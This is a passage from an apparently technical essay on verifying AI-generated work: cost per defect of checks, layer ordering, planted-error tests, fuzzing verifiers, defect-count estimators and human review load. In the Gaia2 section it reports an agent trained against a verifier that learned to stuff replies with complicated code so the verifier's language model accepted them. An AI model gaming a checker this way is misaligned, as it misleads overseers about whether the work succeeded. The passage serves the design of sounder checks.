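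The best check to add next is therefore the one that catches the most remaining defects per dollar. Suppose each check also wrongly rejects 10% of sound artifacts, so that 800 artifacts pass the tests, and that each review costs $1. The reviewer above finds 28 more defects for $800, or about $29 each. Another reviewer might catch only 40% of all defects but 55% of those the tests miss. It would find 44 for $800, or about $18 each, so it is the better choice despite its lower recall. A team can estimate these rates by keeping the defects that earlier checks missed and running each candidate check on them.

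Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors. One of the tools, Refine.ink, caught 57 for about $500, or $8.77 each, and it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. But the general-purpose models together caught 91, and the two tools caught only two more, so Refine.ink cost at least $250 for each error it added to that total.

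Reading the findings also takes time. The eleven configurations that Litvak ranked made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, presumably with many duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right.

### The order of the layers

If each check gives the same verdict whatever ran before it, the order of the checks changes the total cost but not which defects survive them all. At 5 cents per test run, testing the 1,000 artifacts first and reviewing only those that pass costs $850, while reviewing first costs $1,041.

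Macedo ranks checks by the strength of their evidence: deterministic tests, written rules, delayed results from the field, a model's judgement and a person's approval. Macedo also warns against reporting a model's opinion with the confidence of a deterministic test. For most generated code, a sensible order is exact checks that need little compute, then sampled tests, then red-team review, then human review. Each step should leave a record that the next one can use.

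| Layer | What it should pass on |
|---|---|
| Exact checks | The version checked, the exact statement or command, and the result |
| Sampled tests | The properties, how the inputs were drawn, which inputs were excluded, the number of runs and any counterexample |
| Red-team review | Each finding with its cited line or counterexample, any open doubts, and what the reviewer searched |
| A person | The decision, the reason for it, and what nobody examined |

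Models are poor at tracking findings on their own. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-round code review, found that models dropped defects that developers had only partly fixed. They also treated a partial change or a developer's reply as proof that a fix had worked. A team can avoid this by keeping the list of findings in a file and closing an entry only when its counterexample no longer fails. After any edit, the team should also rerun the checks from the first layer, because the edit may have broken something that a quick check would catch.

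### When checks disagree

Suppose the tests and the first reviewer both check all 1,000 artifacts, and their false alarms are independent.

| Verdicts | Defective | Sound | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Only one rejects | 76 | 144 | 35% |
| Both accept | 52 | 648 | 7% |

It is better to return the 80 artifacts that both checks reject and investigate the 220 on which they disagree. Rejecting all 300 would discard 152 sound artifacts, while rejecting only the 80 and accepting the rest would let 128 defective ones through.

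The investigation should start with anything a program can settle, such as a counterexample from the reviewer. A confirmed counterexample outweighs any number of passes, so a vote is unnecessary. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, recommends sending disagreements to a simulator or combining different models, rather than asking one model again. In Litvak's experiment, the general-purpose models found no additional errors when run three times.

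A test may fail because the code, the test itself or the specification is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues built a system that identifies which is at fault and uses the result to improve later checks. If the code was wrong, the system adds the test to the permanent suite. If the contract left out something necessary, it also changes the template for such contracts.

People should handle failures that the system can't classify, settle disputes about what the user wanted, and approve steps that can't be undone, such as sending a payment. Macedo cites evidence that users trust plausible plans too readily, and recommends requiring human approval for irreversible steps rather than routine ones.

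Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second was better at identifying its own mistakes.

A pipeline also needs a rule for when to stop revising, because each revision gives a defective artifact another chance to pass. Macedo suggests naming the possible endings in advance: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. A run stops when several rounds bring no progress or the budget runs out, and neither counts as success. Macedo proposes measuring efficiency as total spending divided by the number of changes that survive verification. If this figure keeps rising, money is probably going to revisions that don't help.

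### Planted errors and sound controls

Measuring a verifier's recall requires knowing where the defects are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. *To Err Is Human* did this in addition to having experts check its AI checker's findings, which gave a precision of 83%. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes and did better on formulas (67%) than on cross-references (54%).

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. In Litvak's first attempt, the models found the errors so easily that the test couldn't distinguish one model from another. Deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main outcome, produced harder errors. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried restored usable detection.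 A test set should therefore include omissions. Where possible, it should also include real past defects, because *RTLReviewBench* reports that artificial bugs concealed how often its reviewers missed bugs.

The test also needs sound artifacts as controls. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs, so a test with only faulty designs would have made them look excellent. The change that helped most was asking for the reasoning before the verdict. (Jin and Chen's prompts, which also led to many false rejections, asked for the verdict first.)

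*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an AI reviewer a short financial brief that contains either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number with two digits swapped or one from another company. The figures come from company filings published after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewer can't have memorised them. A deterministic program scores the final brief, and the experimenters choose how many briefs contain an error.

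Small samples limit what such tests can show. A recall of 70% on 100 planted errors has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the difference between the 71 errors GPT-5.5 found with extra reasoning and the 66 it found without it could easily be due to chance. If a verifier rejects none of 300 sound control artifacts, its false-rejection rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

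Running the verifier several times on the same artifacts doesn't enlarge the sample the way adding new artifacts does. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight cases, counting repeated runs as separate cases lowered a p-value from 0.0625 to 0.017, which would have made an inconclusive result appear statistically significant.

### Unit tests and fuzzing

Many verifiers are programs, so developers can test them like any other program. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a benchmark of AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Their verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a correct sequence that people wrote. The researchers altered these sequences in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. For example, the verifier should still accept a sequence with two unrelated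 actions swapped, but reject one with a reply to the wrong email.

These unit tests run quickly but cover only the mistakes the developers thought of, and the altered sequences may not resemble what an agent would do. Froger and colleagues therefore also had people label 450 real runs. The verifier's verdicts matched 98% of these labels. About 1% of the runs it accepted had failed, and it rejected 5% of the successful ones. A language model that received all the criteria in one prompt matched only 72% of the labels, and 47% of the runs it accepted had failed.

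An early version of the verifier still had a weakness that appeared only when the researchers trained an agent against it. The agent learned to fill its replies with increasingly complicated code, which led the language model inside the verifier to accept them. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on reply style.

*Fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs, can find some of these weaknesses before training begins. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers and ran them through pairs of verifiers, one with a deliberate bug and the other stricter. An answer that only the buggy verifier accepts points to a missing check. The table shows the results as Ray added checks to a verifier of arithmetic answers.

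| Version of the verifier | Wrong answers accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the first number in the reply | 100 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| Also requires a close numerical match | 0 |

The count of zero false acceptances applies only to the wrong answers that Ray's program generated. Ray's tests of code and of structured commands contained no correct answers, so they couldn't reveal false rejections. In a related test, the existing tool jsonschema rejected all 80 faulty commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many inputs a verifier could read and how many it accepted, alongside its false acceptances.

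### Estimating what every reviewer missed

Planted errors measure a verifier on known defects, but a team also wants to know how many unknown ones remain. One method uses the overlap between two reviews. If they are independent, the second review finds the same share of the first review's errors as it finds of all errors. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers they find, m the number in common and N the total. Then m/n₁ = n₂/N, so

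$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

*Context Engineering* (2026) calls this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

The artifacts in Song's experiment contained 150 planted errors. The two reviews found 56 and 64 of them, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 different errors and missed 65. The formula estimates 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors in all, which would mean the reviews missed only 17.

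The estimate is too low because the reviews tended to find the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Opus had found (62.5%), but only 29 of the 94 that Opus had missed (31%). The formula assumes that GPT-5.4 found 62.5% of them all. Errors that neither reviewer can find are worse still, because they don't affect n₁, n₂ or m. The estimate would be 102 even if there were another thousand of them. (Reviewers who specialise in different kinds of error can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high.)

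Chapman's correction to the formula lets it work when the reviewers find no defects in common, but the result can be absurd. In an example from *Context Engineering*, one reviewer found 12 defects and the other found none. The corrected formula gives a total of 12, which would mean that no defects were left to find.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions that account for some defects being harder to find than others. These versions need more reviewers, at least four according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). They still provide no information about a kind of defect that every reviewer misses, so while a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, a low one is weak evidence that it is safe to stop.

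A different estimate gives a better stopping rule for tests that resemble real use. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the risk from undiscovered defects by dividing s, the number of defects that appeared exactly once, by n, the number of user encounters sampled. On average, a defect with probability p of appearing in any one encounter adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to this estimate and p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly less, to the actual risk. The estimate is therefore a little too high on average, however much p varies between defects. In a simulation with 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3% when the true risk was 27.7%.

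If six defects have each appeared once in 400 encounters, the estimate is 1.5%, so a team that tolerates a 1% risk should keep testing. A single sample can give too low an estimate by chance, so the paper recommends testing until an upper bound on the estimate is below the tolerated risk. The method counts only defects that testers recognise, so it might miss an omission like the deposits left out of the HireNimbus invoice.

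### People as the last layer

Someone who knows the business might notice such an omission, but people have limited time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total volume had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

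The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

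AI reviewers may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company, and those who used AI for reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The paper recommends that developers get an AI review of their code before asking a colleague to look at it. It also found that 71% of developers had shifted their reviewing towards higher-level questions such as design and intent. This is probably a good use of their time, since a missing requirement is hard for the earlier layers of checks to catch.

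Human review is least common where agents do the most work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, but the review rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

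Even a person who reads the work will miss a lot. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that human inspections found a median of 30% of defects, with a range from 8.5% to 92.7%. Inspectors found between 0.16 and 6 defects per hour. AI-written text doesn't seem to be easier to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors may have trusted the drafts too much, though their detection rate is also close to the 30% median for inspections.

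When earlier checks work well, the final reviewer has fewer defects to find and can become less attentive. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images, although they knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven judgements missed even more, because a majority is wrong more often than an individual when most individuals are wrong.

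In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work of people who label medical images, and told them after each of these whether they had been right. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the other images. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer of them.

A similar scheme could work for code. If 20 of 1,000 artifacts are defective, adding 225 with planted defects raises the share to 20% and increases the amount of reading by 22.5%. The planted defects would also let the team measure each reviewer's recall. The effect on code reviewers is a guess until someone tests it, and the team has to keep the planted defects from reaching users.

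### The methods compared

The costs in the table come from different studies and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What a pass establishes | Main failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | The statement doesn't mean what the reader thinks | Often minutes of computing, plus expert reading of the statement |
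| Exhaustive test | The output matches the reference for every input in the range | The reference is wrong, or the range is too narrow | Little computing if the range is small |
| Property testing | Violations of the property are rare among inputs like those sampled | A weak property, or inputs that seldom trigger the fault | About $10 per valid bug when a model writes the properties |
| Model review | The reviewer reported no defect | Omissions and blind spots shared with the generator | About 4 cents per planted error for GPT-5.5, before anyone checks its comments |
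| Search for counterexamples | This search found no failing case | A weak search, or one that never ran | More computing, plus a trusted way to confirm each case |
| Human review | A person accepted the artifact | Haste, too much trust, and inattention when defects are rare | Ten minutes to six hours per defect in older inspections |
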